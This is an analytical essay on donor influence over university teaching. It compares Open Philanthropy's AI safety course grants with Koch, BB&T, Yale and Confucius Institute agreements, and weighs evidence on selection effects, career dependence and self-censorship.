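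The comparison works for subject matter but less well for opinions. A scholar of sacred music can be an atheist, but the Koch agreement aimed to advance "the understanding and practice" of free voluntary processes that promote prosperity. An economist who studied those processes and concluded that they needed much heavier regulation would have been working on the right subject but contradicting the agreement's aim. Other funding was also a weak safeguard at a university that had turned to donors because the state was cutting its budget.

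The agreement attracted little attention until May 2011, when Miller and Bellamy criticised it in the Tallahassee Democrat. Barron then asked the faculty senate to investigate. Its committee found that the university had handled the appointments properly, but that several clauses could allow undue influence. For instance, the foundation would withhold money unless the head of economics got a raise and stayed in the job until the programme was running. The committee also raised concerns about a new course with prescribed content, and objected that one group within the department had taken over the large introductory courses, which would reach about 7,000 students a year. Miller and Bellamy thought the press had concentrated on hiring when the curriculum mattered more.

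It is less clear that the money changed anyone's views. The head of economics, Bruce Benson, said he agreed with the Kochs "whether they give us money or not", and the dean said the university would have hired everyone it did even without the money. Defenders of AI safety grants make the same point about professors such as Stephen Luby, who held their opinions before the donor arrived. But even if both men were right, the board could later have used its power against a less sympathetic department.

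Barron concluded, "let's be more careful about how we write these agreements", the Jacksonville Daily Record reported. The university and the foundation signed a new agreement in 2013, which Academe Blog's *An MOU Relating to a Grant from the Koch Foundation* (2015) reproduces. Under it, the department would choose a professor and make an offer before asking the foundation for money, and a refusal by the foundation could not endanger the offer. The advisory board would have two members from the department and one from the foundation.

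The foundation kept other powers. Florida State still promised to make every effort to recruit people who supported the foundation's objectives, and the professors still had to agree to support those objectives. The department had to report each year on the courses taught, the students supervised and how these had advanced the objectives. The foundation could withdraw from much of the arrangement if it reasonably judged this necessary to protect its aims, though it had to keep paying for posts it had already approved in writing.

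The clause most directly about teaching covered a "teaching specialist", who would mostly teach undergraduates in courses such as introductory economics. The donor would keep paying each year only if both the department and the advisory board were satisfied that the specialist was advancing the objectives. The board could act only by unanimous vote, so the foundation's one representative could block its approval. The agreement does not show whether the university ever hired anyone on these terms.

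Jerry Funt, a final-year student, said in KUNC's *Koch Foundation Criticized Again for Influencing Florida State* (2014) that the new agreement gave the Kochs as much power over hiring as before, if not more. In a Florida State University statement, a later president replied that donors had no control over the curriculum, and cited the faculty senate's steering committee, which saw no threat to academic freedom. Funt underestimated how much the new order of decisions protected professors, but the president's assurance is hard to reconcile with the clause on the teaching specialist.

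At George Mason University in Virginia, the Koch Foundation and other donors helped choose professors. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* describes agreements to fund professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre on campus. Five-member committees chose the professors, and the donors named two members of each. The foundation had similar rights over advisory boards, which could recommend dismissing a professor who did not meet the required standards.

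George Mason University's president, Ángel Cabrera, wrote in 2014 that donors did not decide whom the university hired and that academic freedom was "never for sale". In April 2018 he told staff by email that donor agreements from 2003 to 2011 fell short of the independence he expected. In the email, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Tyler Cowen, Koch Brothers Funding, Mercatus Center, George Mason University* (2018), he also said that donors had never had control and that all but the earliest agreements left the final say to the university. The Koch Foundation called the agreements "old and inactive".

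Students and professors had been asking for these documents for years. *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency* describes how they were released. Letiecq, who wrote it, led the local AAUP chapter and campaigned against the university's secrecy. George Mason normally stored gift agreements at a private foundation, which the state's public records law did not cover. But it had kept some in its own filing cabinet, and had to release them after students sued. Cabrera said he had learned of them only the week before. If that is true, a university president can sincerely deny that donors have improper powers and still be wrong, which is a good reason to want the contracts as well as the president's assurances.

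A review that summer found potential problems in 29 of 314 agreements that supported faculty posts, or about 9%. George Mason then rewrote its rules, and CBS News' *George Mason Tightens Donor Rules After Uproar Over Koch* quotes the provost as saying that they would protect academic independence far more explicitly. The university's *Gift Acceptance Policy*, last revised in January 2025, requires it to refuse any gift that interferes with academic programmes or the selection of faculty, or that gives a donor influence over whether particular staff keep their jobs. However, the policy does not apply to grants, which it defines as payments in exchange for specified activities. Money to design and teach a particular course might well count as a grant and so fall under other rules.

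Kamola, Supple and Wilson (2025), in *From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence*, examined 72 agreements that the Koch Foundation signed with academic institutions across the country between 1990 and 2024. Most of those signed in or before 2013 let donors sit on hiring committees. Later agreements used a template with more language about academic freedom, but they often paid for a named person to direct a centre. The researchers consider this a less visible way for donors to keep considerable influence.

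In 2016, the Koch Foundation and an anonymous donor gave George Mason's law school $30 million. The agreement described the dean, Henry Butler, as "a critical part of the School's Mission" and required the university to notify the donor at once if he left. Letiecq, who regards Butler as close to Koch, says the school could have lost tens of millions of dollars by parting with him.

In judging whether a donor controls teaching, the extent of the funded person's authority matters more than whether the grant pays a named person. If paying a named person were enough to establish control, every research grant would qualify, and so would all of Open Philanthropy's course grants. Someone who runs a centre for ten years can hire colleagues, invite speakers and start degrees. Ben Levinstein's grant was for one course in a department that already employed him.

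### Power over readings

The charitable foundation of BB&T, a regional bank, involved itself more in the content of teaching than Koch did. In 2008 it gave Florida State $3 million to encourage discussion of the moral foundations of capitalism. Miller and Bellamy asked for the agreement and got a two-page document with few details. They then asked for the attached letter it mentioned, which contained nearly all the conditions.

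Under the letter, the economics department would create a course called "Morals and Ethics in Economic Systems", with Ayn Rand, the novelist and champion of self-interest, as required reading. The course would enroll 108 students a term at first and up to 500 later. The finance department would add material on free markets, self-interest and individualism to its required courses. Every undergraduate in the business college and every graduate student in finance and economics would get a copy of Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The university would also consult the Ayn Rand Institute on speakers for a lecture series.

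Miller and Bellamy report that the dean responded to such gifts by asking, in effect, why someone shouldn't be allowed to pay for students to read a book. Benson was happy to teach Rand, although he had apparently not thought of it before the money came. A teacher could assign Rand for good reasons, or assign her and then rebut her arguments. The letter is a problem because a teacher who decided that Rand was a poor choice would have had to break an agreement to drop her, whereas Open Philanthropy's grantees could drop any reading.

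The university's senate committee recommended suspending approval of a course called "Market Ethics", which also featured Rand, until the university had clarified how the course related to the donor agreement and the curriculum committee had approved the course again. Another committee was to draw up rules for future grants. Miller and Bellamy did not know how far the university had followed BB&T's instructions, so the letter is evidence of what the donor demanded, but not necessarily of what students read.

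A donor-funded centre in Australia offered money for a degree in Western civilisation. The Australian National University withdrew because the centre wanted a "controlling influence" over the curriculum and staff appointments, according to Times Higher Education's *University donations*. The University of Wollongong accepted A$50 million for the degree without first consulting its academic senate.

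### A forgotten clause at Yale

Yale's programme in grand strategy is a year-long course on statecraft for 20 to 25 students. Nicholas Brady, a former US treasury secretary, and Charles Johnson endowed it with $17.5 million in 2006. For years they did not interfere with the teaching, and the historian Beverly Gage, who became its director, added domestic politics and social movements to a curriculum built around foreign policy.

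In November 2020 Bryan Garsten, who taught in the programme, published a newspaper article attacking President Trump. Brady complained that this was "not what Charlie Johnson and I signed up for", according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Grand strategy director resigns over donor involvement*. He told Gage that she was not teaching the course as Henry Kissinger would, and she agreed.

Brady then turned to a clause in the 2006 agreement providing for a "board of visitors", a panel of five outsiders to advise on the appointment of practitioners, the politicians and officials who help teach the course. Nobody had set up the board, but Yale now did so. Pericles Lewis, a vice provost, said in the Yale Daily News article *After donor pressure, Beverly Gage resigns as Grand Strategy director* that the university was legally obliged to. Gage asked for members with a range of opinions and backgrounds.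 She resigned when Yale announced a board that included Kissinger and others the donors had suggested, and her reasons became public that autumn.

Lewis denied that the donors had exerted undue influence, and said they had expressed a strong wish for Kissinger but had not picked the board's other members. His denial had some support in the formal arrangements, since the board could only advise and had no authority over the readings, and the clause was 14 years old. Yet the programme lost a director who had been changing the curriculum in ways the donors disliked, and Garsten stopped teaching in it too. Yale's president, Peter Salovey, apologised to Gage for the amount of "unsolicited input" she had received. Yale Daily News (2022) later confirmed that the board had gone ahead.

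A year after the resignation, Yale announced that relevant gift agreements would include a clause stating that faculty and staff make all decisions about how to use a gift, according to Yale Daily News' *Salovey promises to clarify donorship protocols*. A committee had also recommended ways for professors to object to a donation, including anonymously.

The Yale case suggests that a donor's restraint so far may not predict how it will behave later. In 2019, Gage's programme would have looked like a model of donor restraint. A one-off course grant carries less risk of later interference because it leaves no endowment or permanent board. A long-lived centre would carry more risk if its agreement contained a clause like Yale's.

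### A donor that supplied the teachers

Confucius Institutes were centres for Chinese language and culture at universities around the world, funded partly by Hanban, a body affiliated with China's education ministry. In December 2018 there were 96 at American colleges and universities, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress. GAO's *Agreements Establishing Confucius Institutes at U.S. Universities Are Similar* (2019) reviewed 90 of the agreements.

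The GAO's findings were milder than many politicians expected. Officials at ten universities it studied closely said they controlled the curriculum and materials, and all the institutes' directors were employees of the American universities. But the American Council on Education's *Senate Hearing Reports Look at Chinese Impact on U.S. Universities* notes that only a third of the agreements mentioned academic freedom or the university's own policies, and that nearly half had confidentiality language.

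The National Association of Scholars, which campaigned against the Confucius Institutes, thought the GAO had been too trusting. China drew up the list of possible teachers, and the universities chose from it. In *Criticizing Confucius Institutes*, the group argues that the final choice means little if a government has already screened everyone on the list for their politics or religion. This objection is serious because a university might have controlled every formal decision and still never have met a candidate who would discuss Tibet frankly. In Open Philanthropy's programme, by contrast, the academics approached the donor.

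Nearly all the American Confucius Institutes have since closed (GAO, *With Nearly All U.S. Confucius Institutes Closed*), but closure did not always end the relationship with the Chinese partner. In *After Confucius Institutes*, the campaigners at the National Association of Scholars counted 28 universities that replaced their institute with a similar programme and 58 that stayed close to their former partner.

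### How the terms compare

| Arrangement | Topic | Readings | Teacher | What the donor received | Terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy course grants | Academic proposed it, usually from the donor's list | Academic chose; donor saw a sample first | Academic applied; donor chose whom to fund | Syllabus, exam if allowed, enrolment, evaluations, short summary | General conditions yes; the grant pages seen are only summaries |
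| Koch at Florida State, 2008 | Agreement set free-enterprise aims | Reviewers found one course with prescribed content | Faculty selected; donor's board could refuse the money | A board to approve and review funded professors | Little known until 2011 |
| BB&T at Florida State, 2008 | Donor | Donor required Ayn Rand | Letter made two department heads the first directors | A new course, free novels for students, a lecture series | Main conditions in a separate letter |
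| Koch and others at George Mason, 2003–2011 | Posts in economics | No donor role reported | Donors named two of five selectors | Seats on boards that could recommend dismissal | Not until 2018 |
| Yale, 2006 | Existing programme | Faculty | Yale; outside board could advise on practitioners | The advisory board, once Yale created it in 2021 | Clause became widely known in 2021 |
| Confucius Institutes | Chinese language and culture | University, according to officials at ten | University chose from China's candidates | A partnership on an American campus | Varied; nearly half had confidentiality language |

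Open Philanthropy had the least formal power of these donors, yet it asked for unusually detailed information about individual classes, including exams and student evaluations, which none of the others is known to have required. A donor can evidently scrutinize teaching closely without controlling it.

The size of the gifts explains some of the contrast. The other American donors gave millions, and a university will concede more for $17.5 million than for $50,000. Open Philanthropy's course grants are therefore weak evidence of what an EA-linked donor would ask for in return for funding a research centre or a permanent post. Judging that would require seeing the agreements behind the larger gifts.

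### What the public documents leave out

The call for proposals sets out what Open Philanthropy wanted from applicants, but it is not a contract. The pages for individual course grants give the amount, the recipient and a brief description of the purpose, but not the text of whatever the parties signed. Most such agreements probably follow the call closely, but BB&T's separate letter shows why a gift should not be judged by its summary alone. Miller and Bellamy also learned that donors commonly make important conditions clear to the university without including them in the written record.

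It isn't always clear whether a university or an individual signed the grant agreement. Open Philanthropy named MIT as the recipient of the first MIT grant, but described the second as a grant to Specter himself. If the money went directly to him, MIT may have had no gift to examine, and rules like Yale's new clause would not have applied.

Two of Open Philanthropy's three grants to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative were well over $250,000, the amount at which CAUT would want an agreement published. Paul Edwards disagreed publicly with the donor, but that doesn't reveal whether the agreement gave Open Philanthropy a right to withdraw, a place on a committee or a say in choosing student fellows. The same uncertainty applies to the fellowship programme at Chicago and to any future endowed post.

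Some grants may not appear on the donor's website. Open Philanthropy said it preferred grants it could discuss openly, but would make an outstanding grant and "refrain from discussing it" if the drawbacks of openness clearly outweighed the benefits. It promised to set a high bar for this. The Koch Foundation now has a policy of publishing its multi-year agreements with universities, but gaps remain. The Center for Media and Democracy, a group critical of the Kochs, found that the three published agreements with George Mason accounted for about $12.3 million, while tax filings showed $68.4 million going to the university and its foundation between 2018 and 2022.

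Nobody seems to have searched for AI safety agreements with anything like the persistence of the students in Virginia. The AAUP's journal devoted its 2025 volume to philanthropy and academic freedom. The contents listed in *Journal of Academic Freedom Explores the Intersection of Philanthropy and Academic Freedom* (Dreiling and García-Caro, 2025) include two articles with Koch in the title and none that mentions AI or effective altruism. The lack of a scandal is therefore only mild evidence that the contracts give donors no control over teaching. But Utah, Illinois and Washington are public universities, so a patient student could ask to see the agreements they signed.

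## Whether money shapes teaching without control

A donor can change what students learn even when the gift agreement has no conditions. It can pay for some topics and not others, and can pick the applicants it likes best. If most jobs in a field depend on the donor's money, people who want those jobs have a reason to share its interests, or at least to keep their criticisms to themselves.

Donors create a selection effect when they choose which topics and applicants to fund, because the choice influences teaching without anyone being told what to say. Career dependence and silence work differently, because recipients adjust their own behavior and the donor may never find out. Critics who say money has shaped AI safety teaching often mean a mixture of these effects, but each would leave different evidence.

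### Choosing topics and applicants

Open Philanthropy said publicly that it wanted courses relevant to its own grantmaking. Its list of topics covered alignment, the long-run effects of advanced AI, catastrophic biological risks, other global catastrophes, effective altruism and longtermism. It did not include discrimination, surveillance or labour. Professors could propose other topics, but the course had to be relevant to the listed areas and to improving the long-term future.

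The effect on students depends on what the teacher would otherwise have taught. If a philosopher planning a seminar on surveillance sees the call for grant proposals and proposes one on longtermism instead, her students get one course about technology and society in place of another. If she would otherwise have taught her usual logic class, the grant has added a subject to the department. If she was going to teach longtermism anyway, the grant has mostly given her summer pay. A grants page looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare a department's courses before and after a grant with those of similar departments that never had one.

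Donors can also choose which version of a subject to fund. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed up the references of 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers on AI safety. The largest group dealt with systems that go wrong when their data contain errors or unusual cases, known as noise and outliers. A teacher who built a course from these papers would spend more time on unreliable classifiers than on human extinction. The search favoured that result, since it looked for the word "robust" and left out the online forums where much of the argument about catastrophe takes place. But the review still shows that a donor who asks for alignment courses, and especially for discussion of existential risk, is choosing one part of a larger field.

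How a donor chooses applicants is much harder to see from outside. Open Philanthropy published a list of successful applicants, but the useful evidence would be the proposals it rejected. If critical proposals failed more often than sympathetic ones from equally accomplished academics, that would suggest the donor prefers applicants who agree with it. A researcher could also compare the later teaching of applicants who narrowly won a grant with that of applicants who narrowly missed one.

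Even if a donor judges applications fairly, the courses it funds might not be balanced. A scholar who regards longtermism as an excuse for the rich is unlikely to ask a longtermist foundation for a summer's salary, even if the foundation says it welcomes critics. The donor would then be choosing from applicants who already leaned towards its views.

Other funders have the same kind of influence. Facebook paid for an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, and the John Templeton Foundation, whose founder had a strong interest in religion, has supported a great deal of philosophy on God and free will. Philosophers who take such money can still reach conclusions the funder dislikes, but the funder has helped decide which questions get conferences, postdoctoral posts and new seminars.

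### Stanford's "Preventing Human Extinction"

Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards were developing the Stanford class in 2018 and first taught it in spring 2019, before Open Philanthropy had given them anything. Its funding therefore did not lead them to create the class.

AI was one of the course's four threats from the start. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, all of which he considered "ultraserious". According to the Anchorage Daily News, he found that some students were more interested in the possibility that AI would match human intelligence and destroy humanity. So the teachers did not have to introduce the idea. The students may have got it from films, popular books or one another, although by 2023 another possible source was a campus club that the professors' initiative sponsored.

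Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, in December 2019. The following spring, the class had two lectures on AI, the same number as on each of the other three threats. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists two further general-support grants, of $69,000 and $56,000, made in July 2020 to the initiative that had grown out of the class. Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million in January 2021. The grant's stated purpose was student education about global catastrophic risks, with no special mention of AI.

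By the summer of 2023, Luby had become more concerned about AI and had reordered his lessons on it to emphasize the "imminent risks". Critics could see this as the donor's views influencing his teaching, but ChatGPT had also come out while he was teaching, and it changed the minds of many people who had no grant. It is also unclear which material Luby moved, since "imminent" could mean a catastrophe that now seemed close or harms that were already happening, such as surveillance. Dated syllabuses for 2019 to 2023 would settle most of this, especially if they showed that the change came before the large grant or only after ChatGPT.

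Defenders can fairly say that the professors had the idea themselves and disagreed about AI in public while their initiative was taking the money. But Edwards, the sceptic of the two, risked unusually little by disagreeing. He had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, had written a book on the military origins of AI, and had served on the United Nations' main climate panel, so losing a grant would not have ended his career. His independence is weak evidence of how free a 25-year-old would feel if their next job depended on the same foundation.

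The critics' best point is about the scale of the funding. Stanford teaches many courses on technology and society, and Open Philanthropy put more than $1.5 million into activities that grew out of this one. The money paid for student research and helped create an initiative with an annual conference and a student club, none of which required a change to the syllabus. A student who liked the class could go on to a fellowship on the same subject, while a student who had taken a good class on biased mortgage software might find no comparable opportunity.

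### Comparing reading lists

A more direct way to look for donor influence is to compare the reading lists of funded and unfunded courses. Open Philanthropy funded Adam Elga and Calvin Baker's course at Princeton and Jake Nebel's at the University of Southern California, and it listed the spring 2020 version of the Stanford class among courses it had not funded.

All three courses included critical material, but they differed more in their coverage of present harms. The Stanford class, the only one without a grant, covered these most, giving one of its two AI lectures to autonomous weapons and threats to democracy. Princeton's one week on AI concentrated on future systems that might seek power, and Nebel's course did not cover AI.

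That is almost no evidence about the donor. Two of the courses were philosophy seminars on longtermism and the third was a survey of catastrophes for first-year students, so their subjects alone could explain the difference. The Stanford teachers' initiative had also received its first $250,000 by then, so their course is a poor example of one unaffected by the money. The sample is tiny too. If half of all such courses left out present harms for reasons unrelated to funding, two courses picked at random would both do so a quarter of the time.

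It is better to compare the same course before and after its grant. The description of Daniel Brown's alignment class at Utah, for example, did not change when the money arrived. A convincing study would need about a hundred syllabuses, matched by subject and level, and readers who did not know which courses had donors. It would also need syllabuses from well before the grant application, because a teacher might make a course more appealing to a donor before applying. Comparing the syllabuses from just before and just after the grant would miss that change.

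### Careers that depend on a few donors

Donors may have more influence over what people choose to study than over any one reading list. Transformer reports that American government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors worried about advanced AI, very often people with strong ties to effective altruism. A few of these donors also support much of the training that leads to jobs. One such programme, MATS, matches early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

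A student could therefore join a club, win a fellowship and take a job at a non-profit, with the same foundation paying for all three. This was partly intentional. The Anchorage Daily News describes Open Philanthropy as setting out to build a pipeline of young people who would join leading companies and press for change from inside. Seeing which research gets people hired is enough to influence the people in that pipeline, even if nobody gives them orders.

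Students' choices can affect what professors study. Mechanistic interpretability became so popular with newcomers that some language researchers took it up because students wanted supervisors. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the attraction in a 2024 paper quoted in Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". But many students must find it fascinating to look inside a machine that can write, and that would attract them whoever was paying.

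One way to separate these explanations is to look at what happens when a major funder drops a topic. If theses and courses drop it too, while its scientific prospects stay much the same, the funding was probably shaping them. Data on where former students work and who pays them would also help. Dependence on donors should be weakening, since Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and AI companies do much of the research themselves. But a graduate who is paid by a company has a different reason for discretion, and former OpenAI staff describe reviewers who worried about how a paper would look.

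### Fear of offending funders

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, both early-career researchers on existential risk, gave the best-known account of pressure to keep quiet. In December 2021, their paper *Democratising Risk* argued that their own field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. It mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they thought built particular moral values into the analysis of risk. They wanted a wider range of people and methods, and more democratic decisions about which risks to take.

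Cremer and Kemp also calculated that by 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. Not all of the AI money was for work on extinction risks. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute alone had received more than $14 million.

In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described her experience of writing the paper with Kemp. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many responded generously. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. These were often senior scholars, who said privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures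 could lose their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors".

She did not say that any funder had threatened them. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she wrote, and she added in a later comment that her own experience of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested they were not. She complained that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs believed the concerns and acted on them.

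Funders responded quickly. William MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to find money for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A grant-maker named Nick promised that such a paper would not count as a "black mark" in any decision he made. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, said it was also interested in funding critiques. Someone about to join Open Philanthropy thought the fear implausible because the organisation already supported many researchers who had their own views. Kemp's centre at Cambridge also seemed to have no Open Philanthropy grant to lose.

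These replies are good evidence that the funders did not want to punish criticism, or at least did not want to seem to, but weaker evidence that nobody would stay silent. A junior researcher cannot easily check why an application failed, and the senior colleague who advises against publishing may also be writing their reference. In the same discussion, a commenter who supported the paper said they used a pseudonym because open disagreement would probably ruin any chance of a job or grant in the movement. Others had thanked the authors in private but asked not to be named.

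Some of the hostility may have been about the paper's quality. One critic complained that it covered too much, asserted more than it argued and skipped obvious replies, such as the case for "differential" technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The same critic said that funders should eventually stop paying for consistently bad arguments and had a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful ones. Another participant answered that it is hard to separate a judgement about quality from dislike of a conclusion. This is a practical difficulty for any donor, because a rejection letter looks the same whether the foundation found a critique weak or irritating, and readers will form their own view of the reason.

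Cremer wanted to break up the largest funders, protect whistle-blowers and give more people a say over grants. A sympathetic commenter asked who would break up the funders, since most are private foundations. Several people agreed that having more funders would help, because someone who had offended one could apply to another.

The episode concerned research, and neither author said that anyone had altered a course. Worry about funding could easily affect teaching too, though. A lecturer who hopes for a second grant, or whose students hope for fellowships, might leave a harsh critic off the reading list without discussing it with anyone, which would leave no document for a journalist to find. Researchers could anonymously survey lecturers with and without grants about what they had avoided assigning, and funders could publish how often known critics apply for grants and receive them.

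Two cases show that taking donor money does not guarantee silence. Transformer named Coefficient Giving as its own main funder in the same article that warned of groupthink among AI safety researchers. Stanford AI Alignment stopped giving away Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after an old racist message of his came to light in 2023, although Gabriel Mukobi regarded the message as Bostrom's failure and not the movement's. These cases do not show how many other people chose to stay quiet.

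### What donor-backed training did to American judges

The best evidence that donor-funded teaching can change people comes from law. In 1976 Henry Manne, a legal scholar, started a two-week economics course for American federal judges. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of it. Manne once wrote to 11 large corporations asking each for $10,000, and stressed what the course might do for antitrust law, which restrains monopolies. All of them paid, ten within a few weeks. The judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

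The teaching was respectable. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, but also Paul Samuelson, who was well to his left. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal who later joined the Supreme Court, praised the course warmly. But one regular instructor remarked that the liberal lecturers had been given unfamiliar topics, and that a liberal teaching supply and demand "is hardly dangerous".

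Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured what happened to the judges afterwards. They matched attendance records to about 200,000 appeal court decisions and a million criminal sentences. Their main analysis left out judges who never attended, because they differed from those who chose to. Instead, they compared how each judge changed after the course with how colleagues on the same court who attended in a different year changed over the same period. This comparison was reasonable because the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck, since for its first decade or so the course had more applicants than places and took them in order of application. Courts also generally assign cases at random, so the trained judges were not simply hearing different disputes.

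After the course, judges used more of the language of economics in their opinions and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental regulators. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. For drug offences the increase was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which fits with Friedman having argued in his lectures for legalising drugs.

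In a smaller set of cases that experts had classified by hand, the authors' most cautious estimate was a rise of 5 points in conservative votes on economic questions. Before the course, 46% of these votes were conservative, so there were 54 points left to gain:

$$\frac{5}{100-46} \approx 9\%$$

On this estimate, the course changed about one in eleven of the votes it could have changed. Ash and colleagues note that this is close to an earlier estimate of Fox News's effect on Republican voting. They also suggest the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative judging between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, though that figure comes from the same small sample.

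Some of the results are fragile. In three of the four versions of the analysis of regulatory cases, the judges' votes had already begun to shift in the three years before they attended. The trend disappears under some reasonable adjustments, but the authors can't rule out that judges signed up when they were already becoming more conservative. The finding on regulators also does not hold when courts and periods with more cases are given more weight, and the change in language faded in the long run. Ash and colleagues nevertheless published the study in a leading peer-reviewed journal in February 2026, and its design is far stronger than that of anything on AI safety courses.

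The study by Ash and colleagues is a serious problem for the argument that a donor who leaves teachers alone has no influence, because its findings don't depend on any lecturer being corrupt or saying anything false. Ash and colleagues argue that judges would have seen through crude propaganda, and that economics persuaded them because scholars were bound by the standards of a real discipline. A listener who knows that a speaker leans one way may still change her mind if she trusts the speaker to report the results honestly. If that is right, academic freedom does not cancel out a donor's influence. It may be part of what makes the money effective, because listeners are less likely to be persuaded by a professor who has been told what to say.

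The comparison with AI safety has limits. The study measured the effect of the course, but there was no version with a neutral funder to compare it with, so there is no way to know how much the donors' choices added. Perhaps any competent introduction to the economics of the 1970s would have moved judges in the same direction. Manne's donors also paid for one course that taught much the same thing to hundreds of people, whereas Open Philanthropy's grantees each wrote their own courses. The judges spent two weeks together, away from home and with their expenses paid, which resembles an effective altruism retreat more than a weekly seminar at Utah. Changing a judge's rulings is also different from changing a student's opinion of AI.

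The study also had an advantage over any study of Open Philanthropy's grants, because Manne took judges in the order they applied, while Open Philanthropy chose its teachers. If the funded teachers sounded like the donor, the grant might have changed them, or the donor might have picked people who already sounded that way.

### The distance between safety and ethics

Critics sometimes attribute the separation between AI safety and AI ethics to donor money. The fullest measurement of that separation is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). The two computer scientists used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

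The separation is real, but some other figures make it look less stark. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields, though only 9.5% of individual papers did. A researcher may therefore write about bias one year and jailbreaks the next without combining them.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that concentration seems to come from the way scientists collaborate, with a few very well-connected people in the middle, and would exist without any quarrel between the fields. Their figures on distance are stronger evidence of a divide, because only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could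 reach each other within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network.

None of this shows that donors caused the gap. Roytburg and Miller list separate "funding streams", conferences and departments among the things that sustain it, but their analysis contains no data on funding. The fields also differ in training and method. Someone who tests whether a model will deceive its operators and someone who interviews people refused housing by an algorithm might never write a paper together, even if the same foundation funded both. The community could also have formed first and then attracted donors.

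A study of co-authors is also weak evidence about teaching, because lecturers can assign papers by people they would never work with. To test whether donors contributed to the separation, researchers could add the funders thanked in each paper's acknowledgements, then check whether people who received a grant went on to write with the other field less often than similar people who did not.

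## Whether the teaching changes what students believe

A donor who shapes a reading list achieves little if the course doesn't change students' opinions. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on an AI safety course, so the evidence comes from surveys of volunteers, career records and experiments on teaching in other subjects. Those experiments suggest that a single class can temporarily shift opinion on a specific question, but that a whole term can leave students' values largely unchanged.

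Students go to university partly to have their minds changed, so a change in their beliefs is not in itself a reason to complain. Critics who allege indoctrination need a way to distinguish it from education.

### A test for indoctrination

Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, sorts philosophers' definitions of indoctrination into three kinds, based on what is taught, how it is taught or how it affects the student. Each kind faces a counterexample. If teaching an ideology always counts as indoctrination, so does an ordinary lesson on why democracy is just. If indoctrination means bypassing students' reason, a skilled indoctrinator can avoid the label by drilling students in arguments for the doctrine and replies to its critics. If it means producing dogmatists, a child who refuses to listen to flat-earthers has been indoctrinated, which seems implausible.

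According to the AAUP's *Freedom in the Classroom* (2007), university instructors indoctrinate when they insist that a contestable claim is true and refuse to let students contest it. In the AAUP's view, instructors may argue hard for a controversial view, and they don't endorse a book by assigning it. ACTA, an organisation of American trustees and alumni, replied that students can't contest a view unless they know it is contestable. The AAUP's own 1915 declaration, which Hicks quotes in *Professors who deserve their positions*, had asked teachers to set out "the divergent opinions of other investigators".

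In *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), Ranalli argues that indoctrination works through content that makes it seem shameful even to take the alternatives seriously. Students taught such content may feel unable to disagree even when they are allowed to.

Together, these ideas give a usable two-part test. The first part is whether students encounter the best objections to the conclusion, preferably in the words of people who believe them. The second is whether students can reject the conclusion without losing marks, money, friends or standing.

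Adam Elga and Calvin Baker's Princeton seminar covers objections well, since it assigned critics of the case for prioritising extinction risk from AI. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) presents a course as a list of open questions, such as whether making AI more capable is in tension with making it safe. But one of those questions is which capabilities "could lead to catastrophic risks", which assumes that some could.

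A syllabus seldom shows what students lose by disagreeing. In a credit course, that depends mostly on whether the teacher marks the argument or the conclusion. Clubs can offer more and so withhold more, including the social approval that Dave, the former Columbia organiser, described. *Applications Open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, from the online course provider BlueDot Impact, is a mild example. It invited participants to "engage, evaluate and debate" the arguments, and also promised to introduce them to others keen to reduce the risks. Nobody would punish a participant who found the arguments weak, but the introductions would be of little use to them.

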